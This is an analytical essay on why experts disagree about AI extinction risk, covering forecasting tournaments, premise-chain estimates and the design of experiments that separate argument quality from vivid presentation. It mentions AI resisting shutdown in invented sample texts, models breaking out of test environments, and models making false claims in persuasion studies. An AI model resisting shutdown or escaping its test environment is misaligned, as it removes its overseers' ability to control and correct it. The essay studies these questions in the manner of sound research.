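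Many respondents didn't know the terms used in AI safety. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and 58 per cent said the same of scalable oversight, which means keeping control of AI systems as they become more capable than people. (Field's abstract gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 per cent thought we could always turn an AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

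There is only weak evidence that experts dismiss AI risks because they don't know the arguments. Those more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief (0.23² ≈ 0.05). Some of the link may run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read the research. Some people may also know the idea without knowing its name, since about half of the sample expected self-preservation drives to emerge, a main prediction of instrumental convergence.

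If experts disagreed mainly because they didn't know the arguments, reading them should reduce the disagreement. Field randomly assigned respondents to read either a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy or the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a Wired article on AI misuse that didn't mention extinction. The warnings had no clear effect. Field thinks this suggests that people's worldviews are firm, but only 87 people reached this part, about 22 per text, and the reading took less than five minutes. The experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as those in the headline and essay experiments.

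Outlook looks like the better explanation, but partly because the "tool" outlook is defined to include the belief that the risks are overstated. Using the outlook to explain that belief is therefore circular. A better test is to find people who have studied the arguments thoroughly and see whether they still disagree.

### Months of argument, little movement

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, counts 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting events across many subjects) and 89 were experts on particular risks. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger,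 Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that although participants had incentives to share their best arguments for four months, neither side materially changed the other's views.

Critics of the tournament, including Scott Alexander, suggested that many participants were new to the arguments and had too many other questions to think about. The institute therefore ran a smaller project on AI alone in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this project, an adversarial collaboration in which opponents worked together to identify evidence that would change their minds.

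Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other 11 were people concerned about AI, whom the institute found with help from the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the wider effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. The typical sceptic put in 80 hours and the typical concerned participant 31. They debated online and in about 35 moderated video calls, and most of the sceptics also attended question sessions with outside experts on AI risk. These were their probabilities of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100:

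| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but by only 8 per cent in log odds, which allow for how far apart the groups started. Little of this convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the danger more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that didn't meet the project's definition. That definition required extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so it excluded a future in which humanity is comfortable but permanently powerless, which would usually count as an AI catastrophe.

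Misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason for the disagreement. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked each group for the other's best arguments, the answers closely matched the other group's own. The concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard, and the sceptics knew that the concerned group thought nobody had solved alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue human values and interests. As Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge, people can list an argument without appreciating its force. But after 80 hours, it is hard to maintain that the sceptics simply hadn't heard the arguments.

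The project can't show how common either view is, because the institute chose people who disagreed strongly. It chose only 22 people, so the medians could also have been quite different if it had invited others.

### What would change their minds?

Participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their estimates. They and the institute came up with about 250 ideas and made quick forecasts on 33 of them, choosing questions whose answers would be known by 2030.

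The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". One pair of participants, whom the institute calls Blake and Yael, shows how this would work:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
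|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer is known | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

If testers found the abilities, Blake and Yael would move further apart, because Yael would react much more strongly. The gap would narrow only if testers found nothing, which both considered more likely. Weighing both outcomes, the institute expected the answer to close about 5 per cent of the gap. A model breaking out of a test environment, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did in the summer of 2026, would not settle the question by itself, because the question also covers copying, resources and shutdown.

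Resolving a crux is unlikely to change a very low estimate by much. A person who gives catastrophe a 0.1 per cent chance can't consistently think there is more than a 10 per cent chance that new evidence will raise their estimate above 1 per cent, since 10 per cent of 1 per cent is already 0.1 per cent. The questions also covered only seven of the 77 years to 2100.

Some answers would probably have widened the gap. One question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates by 2030. Such a drop would reassure most of the concerned group, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered said it would make no difference to them. Two of the five researchers, Nate Soares and Paul Christiano, were still giving grave warnings in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano saw a 50 per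 cent chance of disaster if development continued at full speed. Both groups said they would learn a lot if their own peers changed their minds. That could be conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people would assume a trusted colleague who changed their mind had important new information.

### Agreement about the next thousand years

The groups were much closer about the distant future. Both thought it very likely that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant areas by 2100 (90 per cent for the median sceptic and 88 for the median concerned participant). They also gave fairly similar chances that AI would at some point cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable, but expected this at different times:

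| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns may not add up. The sceptics' median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace some of this disagreement to worldview. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many other large mammals after humans arrived. Both are reasonable precedents, and nothing in the debate could establish which one AI resembles more. The sceptics also doubted that arguments with several theoretical steps were much use for forecasting, and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems.

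Participants would interpret even the same event differently. If the world economy grew by more than 15 per cent in a single year before 2070, ten said they would think catastrophe more likely, eight less likely and four neither. Some would see such growth as evidence that people could control powerful AI well enough to profit from it, while others would see it as a sign of how powerful AI had become.

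### Who forecast AI progress better?

The 2022 tournament included short-term questions whose answers are now known. One was when an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. The superforecasters predicted 2035 and the experts 2030. It happened in 2025, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the superforecasters were off by ten years and the experts by five.

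This counts a little against the assumption that things change slowly. But it is only one question, and someone who correctly predicts how fast AI will improve can still be wrong about whether it will kill anyone. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the groups in the tournament often agreed about near-term progress while disagreeing about extinction.

The superforecasters' good record is also less relevant than it looks, because they earned it on questions that stayed open for an average of 214 days. Assuming that little will change usually works over seven months, so such a contest may favour people who assume it. Nobody, including the AI experts, has a comparable record of forecasting new technologies over 75 years.

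### Breaking the argument into premises

If people disagree about the conclusion, it may help to ask them about each premise. The best-known attempt is a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who divided the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six steps. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened:

| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and acts strategically, at a reasonable cost | 65% | 65% |
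| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5 per cent. Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10 per cent, which requires only small changes to the inputs. Adding ten points to each of the first five steps would raise the result to 12 per cent, and subtracting ten points from each would lower it to about 2 per cent. Two people could therefore give similar answers at every step and reach overall estimates that differ sixfold.

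A common objection to estimating risk by multiplying the chances of many steps is that long chains push the answer down. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage facallacy and illustrates it with the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. Giving Trump a 50 per cent chance at each produced an overall chance of about 2 per cent, and Trump won. This doesn't prove the method wrong, since events with a 2 per cent chance do sometimes happen, but it shows where the method can fail. A candidate who has cleared four hurdles is evidently stronger than people thought, so the fifth should look easier than it did at the start. Similarly, if AI has already done enormous damage despite everyone's precautions, those precautions work badly, and the chance of the next step should be higher than it seems to people judging it from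 today's point of view.

The chain also covers only one route to catastrophe. People can build a similar chain for survival, and which outcome they choose to break into a list of conditions influences their answer. In Rosenberg and colleagues' project, Yael summarised the sceptics' case as "Extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that many things would have to go wrong, and the concerned group's case as "Non-extinction looks conjunctive". For example, survival might require researchers to solve alignment, companies to use the solution, governments to cooperate and criminals to fail. If each has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, survival has a 41 per cent chance and catastrophe 59 per cent.

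Splitting the argument into steps still helps show where two people disagree, even if the final number is unreliable. It works better when people can check the steps. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 forecasting questions whose answers would significantly change participants' views. They linked these into trees, so a forecaster could say how the answer to one question would affect the probability of extinction.

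### Who ends up on each side

Experts also choose their field, employer and colleagues, and those choices are related to what they already believe. The AI safety community grew up largely outside university computer science. Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute was founded in 2000, and much of the early discussion took place on web forums such as LessWrong. Philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the arguments to a wider audience, and effective altruism supplied recruits and money. In a 2024 study, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued that online forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions hold the community together and help produce its ideas. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists work by Ahmed and others that disputes the motives, values and scientific standing of claims about human-level AI.

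If people who believe the case for AI catastrophe are more likely to join AI safety, the field will be full of believers whether or not its arguments are good. Suppose 1,000 researchers read the case and it persuades 100 of them. Half of those 100 go into AI safety, along with 2 per cent of the other 900. The field then has 68 members, of whom 50, or 74 per cent, are believers, although the argument persuaded only 10 per cent of its readers. Near-unanimity among safety researchers is therefore weak evidence that the argument is convincing.

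The same thing happens on the sceptical side. Someone who thinks advanced AI might kill everyone has a good reason not to take a job building it, and someone who takes the job acquires colleagues, a salary and perhaps shares that make the danger unpleasant to think about. In Field's survey, industry respondents were the most likely to call the risks overstated, but academics were almost as likely to, so money can't explain much of this view. One Anthropic team leader also said that more senior employees there worried more, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people simply believed what suited their interests.

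Academic and political loyalties can also encourage scepticism. A researcher who has spent ten years on biased algorithms may think work on extinction risk competes with their own for funding and attention. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *The left is missing out on AI*, argues that the political left has persuaded itself to hate, mock and ignore AI all at once. That may be fair to some writers and magazines, but it doesn't describe left-leaning voters well, since YouGov's later poll found more worry about AI ending humanity among liberals than among conservatives.

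Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) describes the factions in the debate and points out that money, national security and ideology all influence it. Measuring how much they matter is harder and, as with worldview, would require following people over time, starting before they chose a career. If people who joined safety organisations were already worried, selection would explain their views. If they became worried only after joining, the cause could be their colleagues or the evidence they saw at work.

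### The same evidence, read differently

Some informed sceptics expect AI to be powerful. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative. They disagree about what happens next, because they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than the speed of technical progress will. AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials still take years. They criticise AI executives for assuming that superintelligence will overcome such obstacles, and say that some of the industry's fiercest critics make the same assumption. They also criticise people who want to protect existing institutions from any change.

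This position is more developed than "AI is just a tool", but it has some of the same roots. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor objected to treating AI like a separate species, the same comparison the concerned group made in 2023. In Carlsmith's terms, someone with this outlook could accept the first step and put a low probability on the fifth, in which local damage grows into permanent loss of control.

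The argument's weakness is that obstacles to useful technology may not be obstacles to harm. A company needs a regulator's permission to sell a drug, but an AI system that had escaped control would act without permission. Kapoor and colleagues call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks and want to make it central, with alignment as only one of several protections. They don't claim that existing institutions will be enough.

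Patel, by contrast, came to expect superintelligence sooner. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said it was at least most of a decade away. By November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Much of this change came from AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. Two years later, one won the Olympiad gold medal, and in autumn 2026 a model took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

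Evidence, rather than presentation, seems to have changed Patel's mind, especially as Patel had spent the previous year and a half arguing that models' poor ability to learn held them back (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel, 2026). But Patel also mentions months of debate, and figures from AI companies on how much their models speed up research. People aren't always right about what changed their minds, so it is uncertain how much of the change was due to mathematics. The change was also about when superintelligence will arrive, not the chance of catastrophe. In the 2023 project, a question about AI solving new mathematical problems was not a strong crux. If anything, the institute expected the answer to leave the typical pair slightly further apart.

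Kapoor and colleagues have seen the same progress and respond that AI does far better on tasks whose results are easy to check than on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Patel replies, in effect, that AI research is more like the kind of mathematics that models are good at, because companies care whether a new method makes training more efficient and don't need a deep theory of why. This disagreement is much narrower than the one between the 2023 groups, and experiments on automated research could help settle it.

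*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) contains another such disagreement. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 per cent, while Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* put it above 50. They differed mainly over whether AI could keep improving itself very quickly with a fixed supply of computing power. They also disagreed about how well future systems would treat people, and whether the good behaviour of today's models is much evidence either way. More computing experiments could bring them closer on the speed of progress, but even if they fully agreed on that, they could still disagree about whether the resulting machines would be dangerous.

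## How can an experiment separate a good argument from a good presentation?

Researchers can measure the separate effects of an argument and its presentation by varying both independently in one experiment, called a factorial design. Each participant reads either a sound argument or a flawed one, in either plain or vivid prose. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on AI catastrophe, but psychologists have run similar ones on mobile phones, flu medicine and explanations of human behaviour.

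### One essay in four versions

The researchers first write a sound argument and a flawed one for the same conclusion. They then write each of them plainly and vividly, which gives four combinations, or cells. These invented extracts concern a system that won't let anyone turn it off:

| | Plain | Vivid |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound** | Suppose a system stops an engineer from turning it off. Training may explain this, because a system can't finish its tasks once it is off. | Picture Anna lunging for the switch, only to find that the system has locked her out. Training may explain this, because a system can't finish its tasks once it is off. |
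| **Flawed** | Suppose a system stops an engineer from turning it off. Its power may explain this, because a powerful system is one that people can't turn off. | Picture Anna lunging for the switch, only to find that the system has locked her out. Its power may explain this, because a powerful system is one that people can't turn off. |

The flawed argument is circular because it attributes the system's resistance to its power and then defines power as the ability to resist. The vivid versions add a name and some action, but the sentence containing the reasoning stays the same. Real essays would be several hundred words long, and matching them this closely would be much harder.

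A fifth group reads a placebo text. Half of the group could read something plain, such as a history of lighthouses, and the other half a dramatic account of a shipwreck. If the shipwreck account also raises people's stated probability of AI catastrophe, part of a vivid essay's effect probably comes from its mood rather than what it says about AI.

A computer randomly assigns each participant to a group. Participants estimate the probability of AI catastrophe before reading, immediately afterwards and again a month later, because the effects of argument and presentation may not last equally long. People might remember the reasoning longer than the scene, or they might still remember Anna at the switch after forgetting that they found the reasoning weak.

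### Calculating the effects

Suppose the average stated probability rises by the following numbers of percentage points, after subtracting any change in the placebo group:

| | Plain | Vivid | Effect of vividness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sound** | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| **Flawed** | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| **Discernment (sound minus flawed)** | 3 | 1 | |

The argument effect is the average advantage of the sound essays over the flawed ones, (3 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2 points. The presentation effect is the average advantage of the vivid essays over the plain ones, (2 + 4) ÷ 2 = 3 points. Discernment falls from 3 points with plain essays to 1 with vivid ones. Statisticians call this 2-point difference an interaction.

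These invented readers respond to good reasoning, but the vivid but flawed essay still persuades them more than the plain but sound one. A researcher who tested only sound essays would miss this and might conclude that vividness simply helps a good case.

It's hard to say whether the extra 2 points from the vivid version of the sound essay are a mistake, because readers may have skimmed the plain version and read only the vivid one closely. The 5 points from the vivid flawed essay are easier to criticise, because a circular argument gives no reason to change one's mind. But the ideal response may not be exactly zero, because a bad argument can remind people of a good one they already knew.

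The number of participants needed depends on how much individual changes vary. Assume a standard deviation of 15 points, and that the researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true 2-point effect with a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level. To estimate the argument effect, they compare everyone who read a sound essay with everyone who read a flawed one. Each of these halves needs about

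2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² ÷ 2² ≈ 880 people,

where 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level and 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. That makes about 1,760 people across the four cells, plus the placebo group. The same number is enough to detect a presentation effect of 2 points.

Detecting a 2-point interaction takes four times as many people, about 7,060. The interaction is a difference between two differences, each estimated from half of the participants, so its standard error is twice as large. With 1,760 people, the researchers would detect a real 2-point fall in discernment only about 29 per cent of the time, so they would learn very little from finding no significant fall.

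### What similar experiments found

In *Strategic Storytelling*, Krause and Rucker tested strong and weak facts with and without a story. *Facts and stories* (2019) reports that 397 American adults read about an invented phone, which could survive a fall of 30 feet in the strong version and 3 feet in the weak one. Putting the facts in a story made the weak ones more persuasive and the strong ones less so. A second experiment with 389 people had similar results. In a third, 293 people read about an invented flu medicine. Of those who read strong facts alone, 34 per cent gave their email address to receive more information, compared with 18 per cent of those who read the same facts in a story.

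Krause and Rucker conclude that stories disrupt people's ability to evaluate facts. Their experiment would have suggested that stories persuade if it had tested only weak facts, and the opposite if it had tested only strong ones. But the weak facts were weak because they described a less impressive phone, one that survives a 3-foot fall instead of a 30-foot fall, not because the reasoning was bad. To study flawed arguments, researchers have to keep the conclusion the same and weaken the support for it.

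How a story presents its arguments also matters. In later experiments, reported in *Fact versus Fiction*, Krause-Galoni and Rucker found that grouping the arguments together within a story, instead of scattering them, made people think about them more without making the story less absorbing. Researchers therefore need to define "vivid" precisely and shouldn't assume that their result applies to every kind of vividness.

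Research on explanations comes closer to the design described here. In 2008, the psychologist Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people good or circular explanations of psychological findings, with or without irrelevant information about the brain. The irrelevant information made bad explanations more satisfying to novices and students, but not to experts. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, used one of these explanations with 887 German undergraduates over more than a decade. Each student rated one version from −2 to 2:

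| | Without brain information | With brain information |
|---|---|---|
| **Good explanation** | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| **Circular explanation** | −0.04 | 0.07 |
| **Difference** | 0.87 | 0.21 |

The students' ability to tell the explanations apart seems to have dropped by three-quarters. But when Väth and colleagues ran an online study with 18 findings, brain information did not significantly reduce the gap between the ratings of good and circular explanations. It mainly raised the ratings given by people with less expertise. The classroom result may have been specific to one explanation, or the online study may have been too small, with usable answers from only 430 of the planned 1,000 people.

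Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) found that irrelevant brain information improved students' opinion of good and bad explanations alike. An attractive presentation therefore doesn't always make readers worse at telling good explanations from bad ones. Finding out whether it does so for essays about AI requires testing those essays.

### Who decides which argument is sound?

The main difficulty in applying this design to AI catastrophe is that experts disagree about whether the full argument is sound. If believers ran the experiment, they might label their own case sound and the sceptics' case flawed, then report that anyone their own case didn't persuade lacked discernment. Sceptics could do the reverse. Researchers can avoid this problem in at least three ways without deciding who is right about AI.

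One approach is to use only flaws that believers and sceptics both recognise. Before the experiment, researchers could show pairs of short arguments to ten informed believers and ten informed sceptics, without saying which version is meant to be better. They would keep a pair only if, say, at least eight people on each side chose the same version as better supported. Suitable flaws include circular reasoning, treating a single incident as a general pattern, and adding probabilities that should be multiplied. Agreement is easier to get on one step, such as whether a particular test shows that a model resists shutdown, than on the whole case.

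The sceptics on the panel would only have to accept that the better version is sounder than the other, not that it is sound. But flaws that both sides spot easily are probably cruder than the ones they argue about. Participants might notice a circular argument and still miss a subtle mistake about how machines acquire goals. The experiment would then overstate how well they judge arguments in the real debate.

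An experiment can also use matched arguments for and against catastrophe, each in a sound and a flawed version. Suppose the sound argument for catastrophe raises readers' stated probability by 4 points and the flawed one raises it by 3, while the sound argument against lowers it by 1 point and the flawed one has no effect. Readers move much further towards fear than towards scepticism, but discernment, the difference between the effects of the sound and flawed versions, is 1 point in both directions. Someone who tested only the arguments for catastrophe might blame fear for the small difference, even though readers were just as insensitive to flaws in the arguments against it.

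Matched arguments can also show whether vividness helps one side more than the other. AI catastrophe has no known right answer, unlike the conspiracy theories that Costello and colleagues used, but the researchers can still compare how the two sides persuade people. However, matching the arguments doubles the number of essays.

A third possibility is to use old forecasts whose outcomes the researchers know but participants probably don't. Participants might read an argument from several decades ago that a certain technology would spread quickly, then give the probability that it did. The researchers can score each answer by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the forecast came true and 0 if it didn't. An answer of 70 per cent scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the forecast came true and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If people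 score worse after reading vivid versions of the arguments than after reading plain ones, vividness has made them less accurate.

A single forecast would prove little, because good arguments sometimes lead to false predictions and bad ones to true predictions. The researchers would need dozens of forecasts, with a mix of successes and failures. The people rewriting them shouldn't know the outcomes, or they may make the successful ones sound more confident. A trial with other participants would identify outcomes that too many people already know.

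Old forecasts may also be a poor guide to how people judge extinction. The test can't include a correct forecast of human extinction, because nobody would be alive to score it, so it measures how well people judge arguments about technology in general. If the same kind of vividness made people less accurate on old forecasts and less able to tell good short arguments about AI from bad ones, the two results together would be much stronger evidence that it misleads people about AI than either would be alone.

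### Making the versions differ in only one way

With one essay in each cell, the experiment may reveal more about those four essays than about arguments in general. Suppose essays of the same kind differ in persuasiveness with a standard deviation of 2 points, perhaps because some have better opening lines. The choice of essays alone would then give the estimated argument effect a standard error of 2 points, as large as the effect itself, and recruiting more participants wouldn't reduce that error. Using 16 independently written essays per cell would cut it to half a point. Even then, a study with 1,760 people would have about a 63 per cent chance of detecting the 2-point effect, compared with 80 per cent if essays of the same kind were equally persuasive.

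The statistical analysis has to treat the essays, like the participants, as a sample. Väth and colleagues did this with their 18 findings, but many researchers use too few texts to do so. Fong and Grimmer (2023), in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, examined 29 survey experiments from two leading political science journals and found that 97 per cent used only one text per condition.

The researchers could choose 16 topics, such as shutdown, deception or competition between companies, and write all four versions for each, so that they can compare versions without differences between topics affecting the result. Each person should read only one essay, because an essay that raises their stated probability of AI catastrophe would affect their response to the next one. Väth and colleagues were able to ask each person to rate four explanations because the explanations were unrelated.

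The four versions on a topic should also be equally long and make the same number of claims. In a study of 322 people, *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* reports that longer explanations were more satisfying whether or not they mentioned the brain. If the vivid version needs 50 extra words to describe Anna's office, the plain version can also describe the office in 50 extra words of duller prose.

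Having one group of people write the texts and another edit them can help separate an argument from its presentation. Tierney, Katta and colleagues (2025), in *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text*, studied whether political arguments are more persuasive when the writer admits they might be wrong. One group of participants wrote 343 arguments about gun control, climate change or immigration, some humble and some not. A second group removed the humility from the humble texts and added it to the others, trying to leave everything else alone. A third group of 1,400 people then evaluated the resulting 1,830 texts. Because the researchers compared each original with its own edited versions, any feature the editors left unchanged could not explain the difference in evaluations.

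The evaluators also rated how humble the texts were. About 6 per cent of the edits had moved humility in the wrong direction, and Tierney and colleagues removed them. But checking for the intended change isn't enough, because an edit can also change the claim. In one of their examples, the original author said that guns "are" weapons of murder, and the humble version changed this to "can be", which made the claim weaker as well as humbler. Readers found the humble texts less informative and less persuasive, perhaps partly because those texts made weaker claims.

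For essays about AI, independent raters who don't know the study's purpose should therefore score every version for vividness, clarity, certainty and quality of writing. Vivid and plain versions should differ in vividness but not in certainty. The flawed versions should read as smoothly as the sound ones, because otherwise readers may find them less convincing only because the prose is clumsy. At least one person should also list the premises, evidence and inferences in each text and check that the vivid and plain versions of each argument match.

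The texts should carry no author's name, logo or distinctive layout. Some participants may still recognise a well-known writer's style, so the researchers should ask everyone at the end who they think wrote the essay. If many people guess correctly, the researchers should replace that essay in future studies.

### Using a language model to write the versions

Sixteen topics in four versions make 64 essays, and a language model can draft them in minutes. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4 argue against the views of 1,862 Americans on immigration and 1,819 on the role of teachers' politics in schools. GPT-4 sent some people a general message and others a message tailored to them. It had conversations with others, in which it either gave reasons or encouraged them to find their own. It varied the wording from person to person, so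 the results didn't depend on one text. The study also had two control groups, one with an interactive task and one without.

Argyle and colleagues then checked whether the approaches differed in presentation but not in content. They converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The full texts clustered by approach. When another model summarised each text's main argument in one sentence, the summaries overlapped, which suggested that the core arguments were much the same. Most of the approaches moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points, and none was clearly better than the general message.

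This check is useful, but it isn't strict enough to compare sound and flawed arguments, because a one-sentence summary leaves out most of the evidence and reasoning. The sound and circular arguments about Anna's machine could both be summarized as "AI systems may stop people from turning them off", so the check wouldn't detect that one of them is circular.

Language models also tend to change more than the researcher asks them to. In *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Imai and Nakamura (2026) warn that models learn which ideas go together in real writing, so an instruction to change one may alter others. For example, a model asked for a frightening essay might add casualties or express more certainty, and a model asked for a flawed argument might fix the flaw without saying so. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues,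 2026) shows that ignoring these extra changes can seriously bias the estimated effect.

Some models often don't follow the instructions. In the fourth experiment by Costello and colleagues, GPT-5.2 argued for conspiracy theories as instructed in only 21 per cent of conversations, and belief in the theories fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to persuade. Three other models followed the instructions at least 88 per cent of the time, but between 41 and 89 per cent of their claims were false. Researchers who let a model improvise might therefore measure how often it follows instructions or makes false claims. It's safer to generate many versions beforehand, have people check them, and use only the approved ones.

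### When texts differ in many ways

Researchers can't always match articles closely, for instance when they study hundreds of real newspaper articles about AI. Randomly assigning readers to articles makes the readers of vivid and plain articles alike on average, but it doesn't make the articles alike. Suppose 75 per cent of the vivid articles and 25 per cent of the plain ones mention children. If mentioning children adds 4 points to stated probability and vividness adds 1, vividness will appear to add 1 + 4 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 3 points. Comparing vivid and plain articles separately among those that mention children and those that don't gives the correct answer of 1 point.

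Fong and Grimmer recommend using many versions of a text so that researchers can make such comparisons. In one experiment, they tested whether reading about an earlier American commitment to Hong Kong made Americans more willing to help protesters there. They wrote 100 versions of the passage about the commitment and combined them with other passages, making 555,660 different texts possible. Mentioning the commitment raised support by 5.2 points on a 100-point scale in 2019 and by 2.7 points when they repeated the experiment in 2020.

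Texts that mentioned the commitment were also more likely to contain dates from the late 1980s and early 1990s, which could have made the dispute seem more important. Because dates and the commitment didn't always appear together, Fong and Grimmer could adjust for the dates afterwards. The estimates fell only slightly, to 4.7 and 2.5 points. With one text per condition, they would have needed a new experiment to check whether the dates explained the effect.

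Researchers can adjust only for features they have measured. They also shouldn't adjust for part of what they are studying. If an article is vivid because it describes a frightened child, adjusting for that description also removes some of the effect of vividness.

Software can search texts for influential features that nobody has thought of. Fong and Grimmer (2016), in *Discovery of Treatments from Text Corpora*, introduced a way to find such features and estimate their effects. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2022) warns that doing both with the same data can produce misleading results. It recommends using one part of the data to find the features and another to estimate their effects, because a chance pattern in the first part is unlikely to reappear in the second.

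Newer methods use language models to adjust for everything in a text at once. This can fail if the model's description of a text includes the feature under study, a problem that *The Confounder Trap* (2026) examines. If the description of an article always reveals whether it is vivid, researchers can't find a vivid article and a plain one with matching descriptions to compare. Tierney and colleagues tested two methods based on language models, and both did worse than some simple word-counting methods.

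Imai and Nakamura try to avoid this by having an openly available model write or reproduce the texts, then using its internal representation to separate the feature of interest from the rest. Their method was more accurate than earlier ones in simulations. But it assumes that the feature can change while the others stay the same, which is doubtful when a vivid scene also contains a reason. Statistical adjustment can check a well-matched set of essays, but it can't fully replace matching them.

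### Comprehension, guessing and dropout

Participants should answer a few questions about what their essay claimed, whether or not they agreed with it. If readers of the vivid version remember Anna but not the reason the machine locked her out, that may explain any fall in their discernment. The questions should be equally easy to answer from every version.

Excluding people who fail these questions can make the groups different again. In their study of human-like language, Hou and colleagues excluded participants who answered fewer than seven of nine questions correctly. This left 191 of 200 people in one group that read about recommendation systems, but only 162 of 200 in one that read about language models. The harder text may have led to the exclusion of more careless or less knowledgeable readers. It is better to test attention before assigning the essays, then do an intention-to-treat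 analysis, which includes everyone assigned an essay whether or not they finished or understood it.

Comparing two essays about AI reduces demand effects but may not remove them, since a vivid essay can make the answer its author wants more obvious. The researchers can present the study as one about magazine articles and send the follow-up a month later as a separate survey that doesn't mention the essay.

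Researchers can also measure how much participants try to please them. Economists Jonathan de Quidt, Johannes Haushofer and Christopher Roth proposed in 2018 that researchers tell some participants which answer they are hoping for. If telling participants that the researchers expect more worry raises the stated probability of catastrophe by only half a point, participants' own guesses about what the researchers want are unlikely to explain a 3-point effect. Costello and colleagues cite evidence that such demand effects are not a serious problem in online experiments. They add that their participants became more willing to believe conspiracy theories but not more willing to post about them, although pressure to please should have affected both answers.

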